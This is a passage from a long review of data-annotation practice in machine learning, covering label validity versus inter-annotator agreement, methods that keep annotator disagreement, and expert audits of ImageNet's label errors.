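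The paper argues that problems from different sources need different responses, yet it lists the same remedies for ambiguity and subjectivity. Better instructions can settle whether a quoted insult counts as abuse. They can also get annotators to agree about the joke by telling them whose standard to apply, but then the higher agreement shows only that the annotators followed the standard the team chose.

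### Tests of validity that a team could run

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, to be supported with several kinds of evidence. Harvey and colleagues connect five of these kinds to things annotation teams do or could do.

Face validity is whether the labels look right. Eight of the ten interviewees checked this by reading a sample, but teams seldom publish such checks. A more formal check is to relabel part of the dataset from scratch and report how often the new labels differ, as one group of researchers did with a gesture dataset.

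Labels have content validity if they cover all of the concept and nothing else. One interviewee's team tested this by asking people who knew the relevant theories to rate each proposed label for clarity, brevity, practicality and fit with the theory. Such a test might well have stopped the classroom annotators from treating raised hands as engagement, because anyone familiar with teaching would have pointed out that quiet pupils can be engaged too.

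To check convergent validity, a team compares its labels with other valid measurements of the same or a related concept. Jacobs and Wallach describe Sarah Wysocki, a teacher who got a low score from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness although her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all praised her. Such a mismatch is a reason to examine the model. Annotation teams struggle to make this comparison because other teams document their labels poorly. In a review of language datasets that mark negation, a third had no annotation guidelines.

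Two datasets can also match because they share a mistake, just as annotators can agree on a wrong label. American courts use a score called COMPAS to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, and its makers define reoffending as a new arrest. But police sometimes arrest innocent people, and many crimes lead to no arrest. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS would probably correlate with other scores based on arrests, but that this correlation would not show how well it predicts crime.

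Labels have discriminant validity if they carry no information about unrelated things. To test this, a team can train a model to predict something the data shouldn't reveal. Geva, Goldberg and Berant did this in 2019 with widely used language benchmarks and found that a model could often predict which annotator had written an example.

Predictive validity is whether the labels predict something else that should be related to the concept. Two interviewees thought labels were valid if a model trained on them was accurate. That test is too easy if the team measures accuracy against more labels of the same kind, because the model may have learned the annotators' mistakes. The team needs an outcome from outside the dataset that matches what the labels describe. In another study, annotators labelled people's emotions at particular moments in videos of their faces, but the developers judged the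 labels by whether a model could tell if someone was sad in general.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the convergent and discriminant tests to whole benchmarks. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and compared how they ranked the models. Two benchmarks for the same safety concept often gave quite different rankings. Benchmarks for different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same ability did. When scored for accuracy, BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other tests of bias.

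The BBQ result is troubling because BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new models, as Desai and colleagues note. The other results are harder to interpret. Two safety benchmarks may disagree because their builders defined safety differently, and both definitions may be reasonable. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks may agree because models that are good at one are usually good at the other, in which case both kinds of benchmark could be valid.

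### What papers report about their labels

If researchers had replaced checks of validity with measures of agreement, most papers that introduce new labels should report agreement and few should report any other check. Three surveys give some idea of how often papers report each.

Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, examined 164 papers about classifying Twitter posts, 74 of which used new human labels. Geiger and colleagues (2021) surveyed 200 randomly chosen papers from across the sciences, published between 2013 and 2018, and found that 45 used new human labels. Both surveys look mainly at people who apply machine learning, whereas Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, looked at people who build datasets. They read 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 298 of which used human annotators.

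| Survey | Papers with human annotators | Didn't say who labelled | Gave the number of annotators | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues, 2020 | 74 | 24% | 55% | 35% |
| Geiger and colleagues, 2021 | 45 | 42% | 36% | 7% |
| Klie and colleagues | 298 | – | – | 52% |

The share of papers reporting agreement is low because only 37 of the 74 Twitter papers, and 6 of the 45 in the wider sample, said that several people had labelled the same items. Agreement cannot be measured when each item has only one label. Among the papers that did describe overlapping labels, 26 of the 37 and 3 of the 6 reported agreement. Fewer than half of the papers in each sample described instructions that included definitions or examples, and none of the 11 Twitter papers that used crowdworkers reported what the workers were paid.

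Klie and colleagues found that 156 of 298 dataset papers reported annotator agreement, making it the most common way of estimating quality. Only 54 papers gave an error rate, found by checking finished labels and counting the wrong ones, and 28 used control questions with known answers. Authors often seemed to report agreement as a formality. About half gave the number without comment, and some called values below 0.3 "reasonable".

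In their survey, Klie and colleagues judged quality management to be excellent in about 25% of papers, sufficient in 45% and subpar in 30%. The subpar papers did not report agreement, inspection or an error rate, and the most any of them did was combine several labels per item. Klie assigned all the grades alone, so another reader might have graded some papers differently. The sample favours popular datasets from leading conferences, and Klie and colleagues expect ordinary practice to be worse.

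An error rate is closer to a test of validity than agreement is, but it depends on what the checkers count as an error. TACRED is a dataset of sentences labelled with the relation between two named things. Its builders inspected 300 examples and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later went through the dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues treat this as a warning against small samples, but chance can't account for the difference, because a random sample of 300 with 6.7% errors points to a true rate between about 4% and 10%. The two teams must have judged the labels differently, or the sample wasn't representative.

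Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 examples, which makes it doubtful that validity is always too expensive to examine. A team that collects three labels instead of one for each of 10,000 items buys 20,000 extra labels. For the same money, experts could check 500 items even if each check cost 40 times as much as an ordinary label. Showing that labels are valid in every respect may be expensive, but a team can often find out at little expense that many of them are wrong.

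### Validity in language-model benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined validity directly in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then recorded how each benchmark's developers defined, sampled and scored what they wanted to measure.

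Most papers (78%) defined what they measured. Nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely agreed definition. About 53% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. That is a loose count, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. More specific evidence was less common. For example, 35% compared the benchmark with similar ones, and 32% compared models' results with people's. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

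The choice of questions was another weak point. Of the papers, 12% relied entirely on material that was easy to get, and another 27% relied on it partly. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score needn't mean that a model can handle harder arithmetic. No agreement statistic would reveal this problem, and every answer in the key may still be correct.

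The percentages are based on annotators' judgments and are best treated as approximate. Two experts independently read each of 46 papers, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52. Even specialists evidently find it hard to decide whether a definition is contested or whether an argument counts as evidence of validity.

Bean and colleagues respond with a checklist for benchmark builders that concentrates on validity. Its recommendations include defining the concept being measured, testing for unrelated skills that affect the score, and studying the errors models make. They also cite BetterBench, a 2024 paper in which Reuel and colleagues gathered recommendations for the whole life of a benchmark.

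### Displacement or general neglect

The surveys don't fit the argument well in one respect. If agreement had displaced validity, papers should routinely report agreement, but about two-thirds of the Twitter papers, more than nine-tenths of the papers in the wider sample and nearly half of the dataset papers didn't. Many authors didn't even say who had done the labelling. This looks more like a lack of interest in how labels are produced than the pursuit of the wrong measure of quality.

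Defenders of the argument have two good replies. One is that the argument concerns people who build shared datasets, and they report agreement far more often than people who label data for a single application. They also check agreement more often than anything else, and nearly three times as often as they count errors. The other reply is that some researchers may have measured agreement and left out the figure. Geiger and colleagues reported their own low agreement figures but admitted that they had been tempted to omit them. Researchers who value high agreement have a motive to leave out a poor result, so they may have cared about agreement even if their paper gives no figure.

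But many failures of validity have nothing to do with agreement. Jacobs and Wallach leave agreement between annotators out of their framework because it matters less for the kind of measurement they discuss, and their main examples involve no annotators. One is the statistical scoring of teachers from their pupils' test results, which gave the same New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. School districts used a number that was already available and paid too little attention to what it measured. In the same way, medical costs came to stand for medical need and the mugshots came to stand for criminality.

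The historical claim that attention has shifted is weaker still, because showing it would require comparing papers from before and after the rise of crowdsourcing, which none of these surveys does. Most of the papers that Klie and colleagues examined date from 2018 or later, and the survey by Bean and colleagues starts in 2018. The surveys also didn't measure whether authors were pursuing size. Paullada and colleagues show that researchers praised scale and complained about the cost of careful annotation, but careful annotation didn't guarantee validity in the earlier period. For example, TIMIT, a speech collection from the 1980s, drew its speakers mainly from one company.

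The interviews suggest that researchers still pay some attention to validity that they no longer report in publications. Eight of ten researchers looked through their labels to see whether they made sense, but they generally published nothing about it. Reviewers could change that by asking for the results.

So far, there is better evidence that data work is generally neglected than that agreement has displaced validity. This affects what reviewers should ask of authors. Demanding agreement more often will make things worse if it crowds out better checks, but if most authors check very little, asking for both agreement and an inspected sample would be an improvement. Klie and colleagues have published their data, so it should be possible to find out whether teams that report agreement are more or less likely than others to inspect their labels.

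## The view that disagreement between annotators should be kept

Checking whether a label is valid assumes that a right label exists. Some researchers doubt this for many annotation tasks, especially those that involve judging language. If reasonable people read the same comment differently, a team hides the difference by aiming for high agreement or by publishing a single label, even a carefully checked one. These researchers would keep every annotator's answer and train models on all of them.

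### The case against one truth per example

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue against seven "myths" of annotation, including the beliefs that every example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, and that detailed guidelines help. Most of their evidence comes from medical sentences in which annotators named the relation between two marked terms. One sentence linked a disease to gadolinium agents given to patients with kidney failure. Some annotators chose "cause" and others chose "side effect". The official definitions distinguish the two, but neither experts nor laypeople could tell which one the sentence expressed.

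Disagreement can also show which examples are unclear. All the annotators agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed a treatment relation. They split over a sentence about using DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce, which only implies that antibiotics treat the disease. Aroyo and Welty give each sentence a clarity score. When each annotator picks only one relation, the score is the number of votes for the most popular relation divided by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts. Ten matching votes score 1, and a 6–4 split scores 6/√52, or about 0.83. Unclear sentences then count for less in training and testing.

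They object that detailed guidelines can make annotators agree on an answer they don't believe. One set of guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as fixed. Under that rule, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" places Lewinsky in the capital.

Aroyo and Welty go further than their evidence when they write that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative". They report that the crowd was 81% accurate and medical experts 79%, and they fault the experts for marking relations the experts knew to be true but the sentence didn't state. Both the accuracy figures and the criticism of the experts make sense only if some readings are wrong.

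Plank (2022) makes a more moderate case in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. "Human label variation" is Plank's term for plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that two differing views can't both hold. Majority voting makes sense for deciding whether an image contains a bird, but less sense for labelling an ambiguous reply. When someone asks if everything is OK, "I'm just mad at my agent" could mean yes or no.

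Plank wants researchers to publish individual annotators' labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset, and to test models against them. Most papers that proposed ways of learning from disagreement still scored their models against a single label per item.

### Annotators' backgrounds

Some variation in labels depends on who the annotators are. In *Whose Ground Truth?*, Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) argue that experience of a problem can be a form of expertise, as medical training is. They cite a survey in which women who had experienced online abuse were more likely than men to identify it as abuse. Another study they cite, of tweets by young people in Chicago, required annotators who knew the local language and gang activity. Such knowledge doesn't always correspond to demographic groups. For instance, feminist and anti-racist activists label hate speech differently from ordinary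 crowdworkers.

In an invented example, ten annotators read the comment "Who gave the wheelchair brigade the front row?" The four who use wheelchairs call it abusive, and the other six call it harmless. The table compares this comment with two others that would get the same majority label.

| What the team keeps | Split by group | Split unrelated to group | No split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not abusive | Not abusive | Not abusive |
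| Share who said "abusive" | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Individual labels | 4 of 4 wheelchair users, 0 of 6 others | 2 of 4 wheelchair users, 2 of 6 others | 0 of 10 |

The majority vote discards both the size of the split and which annotators chose each label. A model that labels a hundred comments like the first one harmless would score 100% against the majority labels while disagreeing with every wheelchair user on every comment. Keeping the percentages would show that annotators disagreed, but only the individual labels show which annotators were on each side.

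Agreement statistics can make matters worse, because a team can raise its agreement by recruiting fewer of the people a comment is about. On the first comment, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of annotators agree, or 47%. If the team had recruited only one wheelchair user among the ten, 36 pairs would agree, or 80%.

If the team draws only three of these ten annotators at random, wheelchair users will be in the majority a third of the time. Across many similar comments, majority voting would label about a third abusive and the rest harmless, even though every annotator was consistent. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that majority voting can turn consistent opinions into noise in this way.

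### Fifty annotators per item

If disagreement is mostly noise, labels should converge on a single answer as more people label the same item. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 people on Mechanical Turk rate each pair, using a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first.

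The researchers removed 14 people whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's and 37 who had given too few usable ratings. They also rescaled the ratings, because people use sliders differently. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

They reasoned that noisy ratings of a pair with one right answer should form a single bell curve, wide for hard pairs and narrow for easy ones, while two competing readings should produce two peaks. For each pair they set aside ten ratings at random and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. They then compared how well the models predicted the ten remaining ratings, because a second peak that had appeared by chance would not help predict new ratings.

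The ratings for most pairs had a single peak. About 20% of pairs had a second peak that carried more than a fifth of the weight. People split, for example, over whether "swatting" something means hitting it with force. Where the two models differed, the one with extra peaks usually predicted the new ratings better.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether annotators disagreed because they had filled in missing context in different ways. They collected ratings for pairs of single words, then for the same words in sentences, and then with a paragraph of context. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. The effort of reading longer texts could explain some of the increase, but tiredness alone shouldn't produce separate humps in the distribution of ratings. The advantage of allowing extra humps in a model of the ratings roughly doubled between words and sentences and then levelled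 off.

The experiment is good evidence that some splits are reproducible. It doesn't show that both readings are acceptable, since a common misreading would also produce a stable second hump. The slider may cause some second humps, because ratings that pile up at one end of it don't fit a single bell curve well. The researchers chose the pairs to cover a variety of inferences, so the 20% is not a general rate.

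Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether BERT, a language model released in 2018, had learned these splits from training on single labels. Even on pairs where its top answer matched the majority's, its probabilities fitted the human ratings poorly. For example, it gave one answer a high probability on a pair that divided people, and spread its probability across answers on a pair where people agreed.

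### Models that predict each annotator

Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict how each annotator would label a post. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for hate speech by at least three of 18 annotators. The model used shared BERT layers to turn a post into a list of numbers, and a separate final layer for each annotator to turn those numbers into a predicted label. The researchers then compared the majority of the 18 predictions with the majority of the real labels.

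In the table, precision is the share of posts flagged by the model that the majority of annotators had called hate speech. Recall is the share of posts the majority had called hate speech that the model flagged, and F1 combines the two.

| Training method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels only | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| A separate model for each annotator | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 |
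| A shared model with a final layer for each annotator | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |

The shared model did best overall, with fewer false alarms but more missed posts than the model trained on majority labels. Separate models did worst, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train one. Sharing added only about two minutes to a twenty-minute training run.

The results for emotions were mixed. On Reddit posts labelled by 82 people, the shared model scored higher than the model trained on majority labels for two emotions out of six. It scored higher for four when the researchers kept only the 53 annotators who had each supplied more than 1,000 labels. The ranges of scores largely overlapped in both tests.

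A more consistent benefit was a better estimate of uncertainty. Except in one emotion test, the spread of the predicted labels tracked the annotators' actual disagreement more closely than standard measures of a model's confidence. On the Gab posts, the spread, which can range from 0 to 0.25, averaged 0.049 when the model's majority prediction was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. A website could use the spread to decide which posts to send to a human moderator.

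### Models that predict the whole distribution

A simpler method is to train a model on the shares of annotators who chose each answer, known as soft labels. Let q be the probability the model gives to "abusive" for the wheelchair comment. Training on the majority label minimises −ln(1 − q), which pushes q towards 0. Training on the soft label minimises

−0.4 ln q − 0.6 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.4, the share of annotators who said "abusive". *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels because majority labels force models into false confidence on ambiguous items.

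A team can get the same effect with ordinary labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes drawing one annotator's answer at random for each item in every round of training. Here the label would be "abusive" 40% of the time, and the average adjustment to the model would be the same as with the soft label. This view seems to share some ground with that of the advocates of cheap single labels, because one label from a random annotator on each of many similar comments also preserves the overall split, though not who was on each side. Majority voting removes the split.

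Soft labels seem to help most where items are truly ambiguous. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), soft labels improved accuracy by 4.0 to 7.1 points over new majority labels on a set of ambiguous digit images, and by less on the ordinary MNIST digits. Elaborate methods may not be necessary, since *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) cites a large 2025 comparison in which soft labels, or treating each annotator's label as a separate training example, beat more complex approaches. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and predicts each group's answer.

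*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of a regular competition on this problem, in which 15 teams predicted either the distribution of labels or each annotator's own answer. In one item, four annotators rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is in meaning to "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −3, −1, 4 and 5, so the average, 1.25, is more than two points from every answer. One team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), found in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that large language models could effectively predict an annotator's new labels after seeing examples of that person's earlier ones.

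### Current practice

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven conferences and report that majority voting remains standard. Many teams, they report, avoid diverse groups of annotators for fear that subjectivity will make results hard to reproduce. They also report that crowdworkers who worry about not being paid suppress their own views and guess what the requester wants. In one study they cite, changing the make-up of a simulated jury changed 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic.

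Munir and colleagues also describe a shift towards having people check labels proposed by a model. Checkers tend to accept a plausible suggestion, so two of them may agree only because they saw the same suggestion. The review is a better guide to the arguments than to how common each practice is, because its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "perspectivis*", which favour papers that support its conclusions.

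Language models are not yet a good substitute for a varied group of annotators. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites recent work in which models' label distributions only partly matched people's. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models generally agree more with the majority vote of three human coders than with the individual coders. This doesn't necessarily mean that models ignore minority views, because a majority vote also removes individual coders' mistakes.

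### Carelessness, decisions and counting views

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that much of this research overlooks the mixture of noise and meaningful variation in labels. Aroyo and Welty flag workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective at identifying poor workers. This test would not flag the four wheelchair users, because they agree with one another, but it could mistake a lone wheelchair user for a careless worker.

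Asking annotators for their reasons is a more promising way to separate errors from real disagreement. Leonardelli and colleagues describe the VariErr dataset, for which four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained their choices. The annotators then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations supported its label. A label that nobody can defend on reflection is probably an error, while an unusual label with a sound explanation deserves to stay. This takes far more work than counting votes, and people may still defend a mistake they share. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) support keeping disagreement, but in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* they list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem and ask when it is possible at all.

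Another objection is that decisions need one answer, since a moderator has to either remove a comment or leave it up. Even Munir and colleagues passed papers through their first screening when two of three reviewers agreed. Davani and colleagues reply that a team can combine the predictions at the end, with a rule that suits the purpose. A website might hide a comment if 30% of people would find it abusive, or if most members of the group it mentions would. This is a good answer, but someone still has to choose the rule and test the decisions it produces. As *Instance-Level Costs* notes, measuring how closely a model matches the human distribution doesn't measure how good its decisions are.

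Counting views also doesn't show which are right. Kucharski's *When is the "ground truth" not quite the whole truth?* contrasts guessing the weight of an ox, which can be checked with a scale, with deciding whether a statement expresses gratitude or approval. Advocates of keeping disagreement sometimes blur this difference. Cabitza and colleagues cite a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none matched the majority more than 89% of the time. They conclude that the majority represented the radiologists poorly. But if 13 independent readers were each right 85% of the time, each would match the majority on only about 85% of images, and the majority would still be an excellent label for a diagnosis because it would be right 99.9% of the time.

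### Common ground with the validity critics

People who want to keep disagreement between annotators distrust agreement scores, as the validity critics do. Both groups also want teams to document who labelled the data and to choose annotators with relevant knowledge. But when informed annotators still disagree, a validity critic would look for a better definition or better evidence to settle the matter, whereas Plank would often accept several answers.

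If the four wheelchair users recognise the wheelchair comment as a common taunt that the other six annotators don't know, they are right, and a 40% label preserves the others' mistake. If all ten understand the comment but disagree about how much mockery is acceptable, a single label misrepresents their views. The votes are the same in both cases, so the team has to ask the annotators for their reasons.

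Whether to keep disagreement also depends on the dataset's purpose. Denton and colleagues accept that a team labelling comments against a platform's written policy may want annotators to set their own experience aside. In that case, a dissenting label may be a misreading of the policy. If the team wants to know what people find offensive, the same label is useful evidence, provided that the annotators resemble those people. A 60–40 split among ten crowdworkers can misrepresent the wider public, just as a majority vote can.

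Once a team has paid for several labels per item, keeping them costs almost nothing. Anyone can later calculate a majority vote from the individual labels, which can't be recovered if the team keeps only the vote.

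## Does agreement show that labels are right? The case of ImageNet

ImageNet is a good dataset for testing whether agreement shows that labels are right, because an animal in a clear photograph belongs to one species whatever anyone thinks, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is abusive. ImageNet's builders kept an image only when enough crowdworkers accepted its label. Later researchers have re-examined the same images using experts, trained annotators and different questions.

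### How the builders collected and checked images

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) built *ImageNet* to illustrate most of the nouns in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. "Husky", for example, comes under "working dog", then "dog", and eventually "mammal". WordNet has about 80,000 noun groups, and the researchers wanted 500 to 1,000 images for each group they included.

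ImageNet's builders began by entering each category's synonyms into several search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand images per query, so the builders added words from the parent category, searching for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidate images per category on average, but typically only about a tenth of image search results were accurate.

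Workers on Mechanical Turk then each saw a set of candidate images with the definition of one category and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the named object. The builders told them to accept images regardless of clutter or the number of objects. Workers could accept a photograph from a search for "whippet" as a whippet or reject it, but they could not give it a better label.

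The number of votes an image needed depended on its category. Almost anyone can recognise a cat, but six workers split three to three over whether one photograph showed a Burmese cat. The builders took a random sample of images from each category, had at least ten workers vote on each one, and used the results to estimate how likely an image was to belong to the category given any combination of votes. They then collected votes on each remaining image until this probability, which they called confidence, reached a fixed threshold.

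| Votes on an image | Confidence for "cat" | Confidence for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 no | 0.07 | 0.23 |

For "cat", the second yes vote raises the odds that an image is good from 0.85/0.15 to 0.97/0.03, a factor of about 5.7. For "Burmese cat", the factor is only about 2.2. At roughly that rate, a "Burmese cat" image needs about five yes votes, the number Deng and colleagues suggest, to reach the confidence that a "cat" image reaches with two.

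This was a sensible way to allocate votes, but the confidence figures depend on what counts as a good image. Deng and colleagues mention no expert labels for the sample, so they presumably counted an image as good if most of the ten or more workers had accepted it. If so, 0.97 is the chance that a larger crowd would also accept the image, which is little evidence that the crowd is right.

### The 99.7% check

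Deng and colleagues wanted ImageNet to be accurate as well as large. They criticised an earlier collection of 80 million tiny images, taken directly from search engines, because perhaps only 10 to 25% of the images in each category were clean. To test ImageNet, they had an independent group check the images in 80 randomly chosen categories of mammals and vehicles, from the broadest to the most specific. The group judged 99.7% of the images correct.

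Most researchers use "ImageNet" to mean a benchmark of 1,000 categories selected for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built it. They collected and labelled images in the same way as before, and in 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to make the task harder. The benchmark had about 1.28 million training images, 100,000 test images, and 50,000 "validation" images, on which researchers usually report their models' scores. The organisers checked 1,500 of the test images themselves and found five errors, so the labels were again 99.7% correct.

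Later audits estimated that about 12% of the validation images were wrongly labelled, even though two separate checks had agreed on a much lower rate. At 12%, the organisers should have found about 180 errors in 1,500 images. Chance can't explain the gap, and neither can a difference between the images, because the organisers had divided one pool of images randomly between validation and test. They must have been counting something else as an error.

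### How a yes-or-no question hides mistakes

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, tested how much the original question could detect. They took 10,000 validation images, ten from each category, and collected about 14 possible labels per image from the guesses of ten models, along with the ImageNet label. They then asked new crowdworkers the original question about each label. In an example from the paper's appendix, workers saw a grid of 48 images and ticked those containing a Lhasa apso. Nine workers answered each grid.

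For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the one in ImageNet. Some of these images contained several objects, so more than one label was true. But workers also accepted several labels, as many as ten, for images in which they saw only one object. Many of those labels were incompatible. For instance, ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a dog can't be both a Staffordshire bull terrier and an American Staffordshire terrier.

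When workers would accept either of two labels, their votes can't determine which one is right, so the image keeps the label used in the search that found it. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that the search engines may have influenced ImageNet's labels more than the annotators did.

An invented example shows how this produces labels that are wrong but widely accepted. A search for one breed of terrier returns 100 photographs, of which 50 show the right breed, 30 show a similar breed, and 20 show something else, such as a kennel. Each worker independently accepts the right breed 95% of the time, the similar breed 80% of the time, and anything else 2% of the time. The team keeps a photograph if most workers accept it.

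| Workers per photograph | Right breed kept | Similar breed kept | Others kept | Kept photographs with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 | 24.0 | 0.4 | 34% |
| 3 | 49.6 | 26.9 | 0.0 | 35% |
| 9 | 50.0 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 37% |

Voting removes the photographs of kennels, so the result looks clean. It keeps the photographs of the similar breed because most workers think it is the right one, and extra votes make this error slightly more common. If nine more workers of the same kind checked the photographs that the first nine had kept, their majority vote would approve over 99% of them, even though 37% have the wrong label.

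This is probably the main reason the early checks found so few errors. The checkers judged whether each label was correct, and a label that names a similar species or breed will look correct to anyone who can't tell the two apart. The 99.7% figure is good evidence that the builders removed nearly all the obviously wrong images from their search results, a considerable achievement given that about 90% of such results were wrong. It is poor evidence that the labels are right where categories differ only slightly, as many in the benchmark do.

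Some later results fit this explanation. Tsipras and colleagues found only 150 images (1.5% of their sample) whose ImageNet label no worker accepted. This rate is much closer to the builders' 0.3% than to 12%.

### Correct labels that don't suit the task

Workers can also rightly answer yes when asked whether a label fits an image, even though the label is a bad answer to the benchmark's task of naming one category out of 1,000. In a second stage, Tsipras and colleagues showed workers the most plausible labels for an image side by side. The workers chose one label for each distinct object and identified the main object.

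Workers saw objects from more than one category in over a fifth of the images. In 650 of these 2,156 images, most workers chose a main object that didn't match the ImageNet label. One such label is "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, which often appears in photographs where a military uniform is more prominent. The original workers were right to accept this label because the helmet is in the picture, but a model that answers "military uniform" is marked wrong even though most people would give the same answer.

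Seeing the labels together also made workers much more selective about single objects. Much of their earlier confusion therefore came from how the builders had asked the question, and a team could reduce it without hiring more knowledgeable workers. Workers could not avoid some of the confusion, because the task had given them overlapping Wikipedia links for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer".

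Tsipras and colleagues also used untrained workers. When those workers rejected an ImageNet label for a dog, the label may well have been right, since a search engine could have found the picture on a breeder's website. The experiment is strong evidence that crowd approval was a weak filter, but it doesn't measure the error rate of breed and species labels.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the whole validation set. Five raters looked at each disputed image with up to eight candidate labels and answered yes, no or maybe to each label. Some original labels, such as "quill" for a feather boa and "passenger car" for a school bus, seemed reasonable until raters saw the alternatives. The raters' answers left 3,163 of the 50,000 images without any acceptable label. About 29% of the re-annotated images had several acceptable labels, either because they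 contained several objects or because ImageNet had two names for the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

Beyer and colleagues also found evidence that the choice among valid labels followed a pattern. Most photographs of desktop computers also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, each of which is an ImageNet category. If the builders' choice among these labels had been arbitrary, a model could match the label "desktop computer" only about 30% of the time. Two models matched it 71% of the time, so they must have learned clues to which search had found the picture.

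To save work, Beyer and colleagues kept the original label wherever all their models agreed with it, which saved them from rechecking about half the images. Like the crowd, the models could easily agree with a wrong label, because many of them had learned from training images that ImageNet's builders had labelled in the same way.

### What wildlife experts found

Animals provide the clearest test because experts can often identify them beyond reasonable doubt. Earlier critics had focused on ImageNet's categories of people and objects. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, recruited 20 wildlife specialists to check all 13,450 validation images in the 269 categories of wild animals. For most groups of animals, two or three specialists worked separately and the majority decided, with the existing label kept in a tie.

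The specialists found that 12.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in 16 categories at least half of the images were wrong. The errors had recognisable causes:

| Category | Share wrong | What the wrong images mostly show |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch (the Eurasian species) | 90% | The American goldfinch |
| Kit fox (a species) | 92% | Young foxes of other species, also called kits |
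| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle (a family) | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves |
| Crane | 22% | Herons and egrets |

Almost every image in the category "black-footed ferret" shows a domestic ferret, usually inside someone's house. The black-footed ferret is an endangered, nocturnal animal that few people photograph. Luccioni and Rolnick think it likely that the search engine returned pictures of pets and that the workers, who saw a ferret, approved them. Photographers had often made the same mistake when captioning their pictures, so the search engine and the workers weren't independent sources.

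More votes would have helped little with the ferrets. Extra votes worked well in most of Snow and colleagues' language tasks because the tasks needed little specialist knowledge and the workers made different mistakes from one another.

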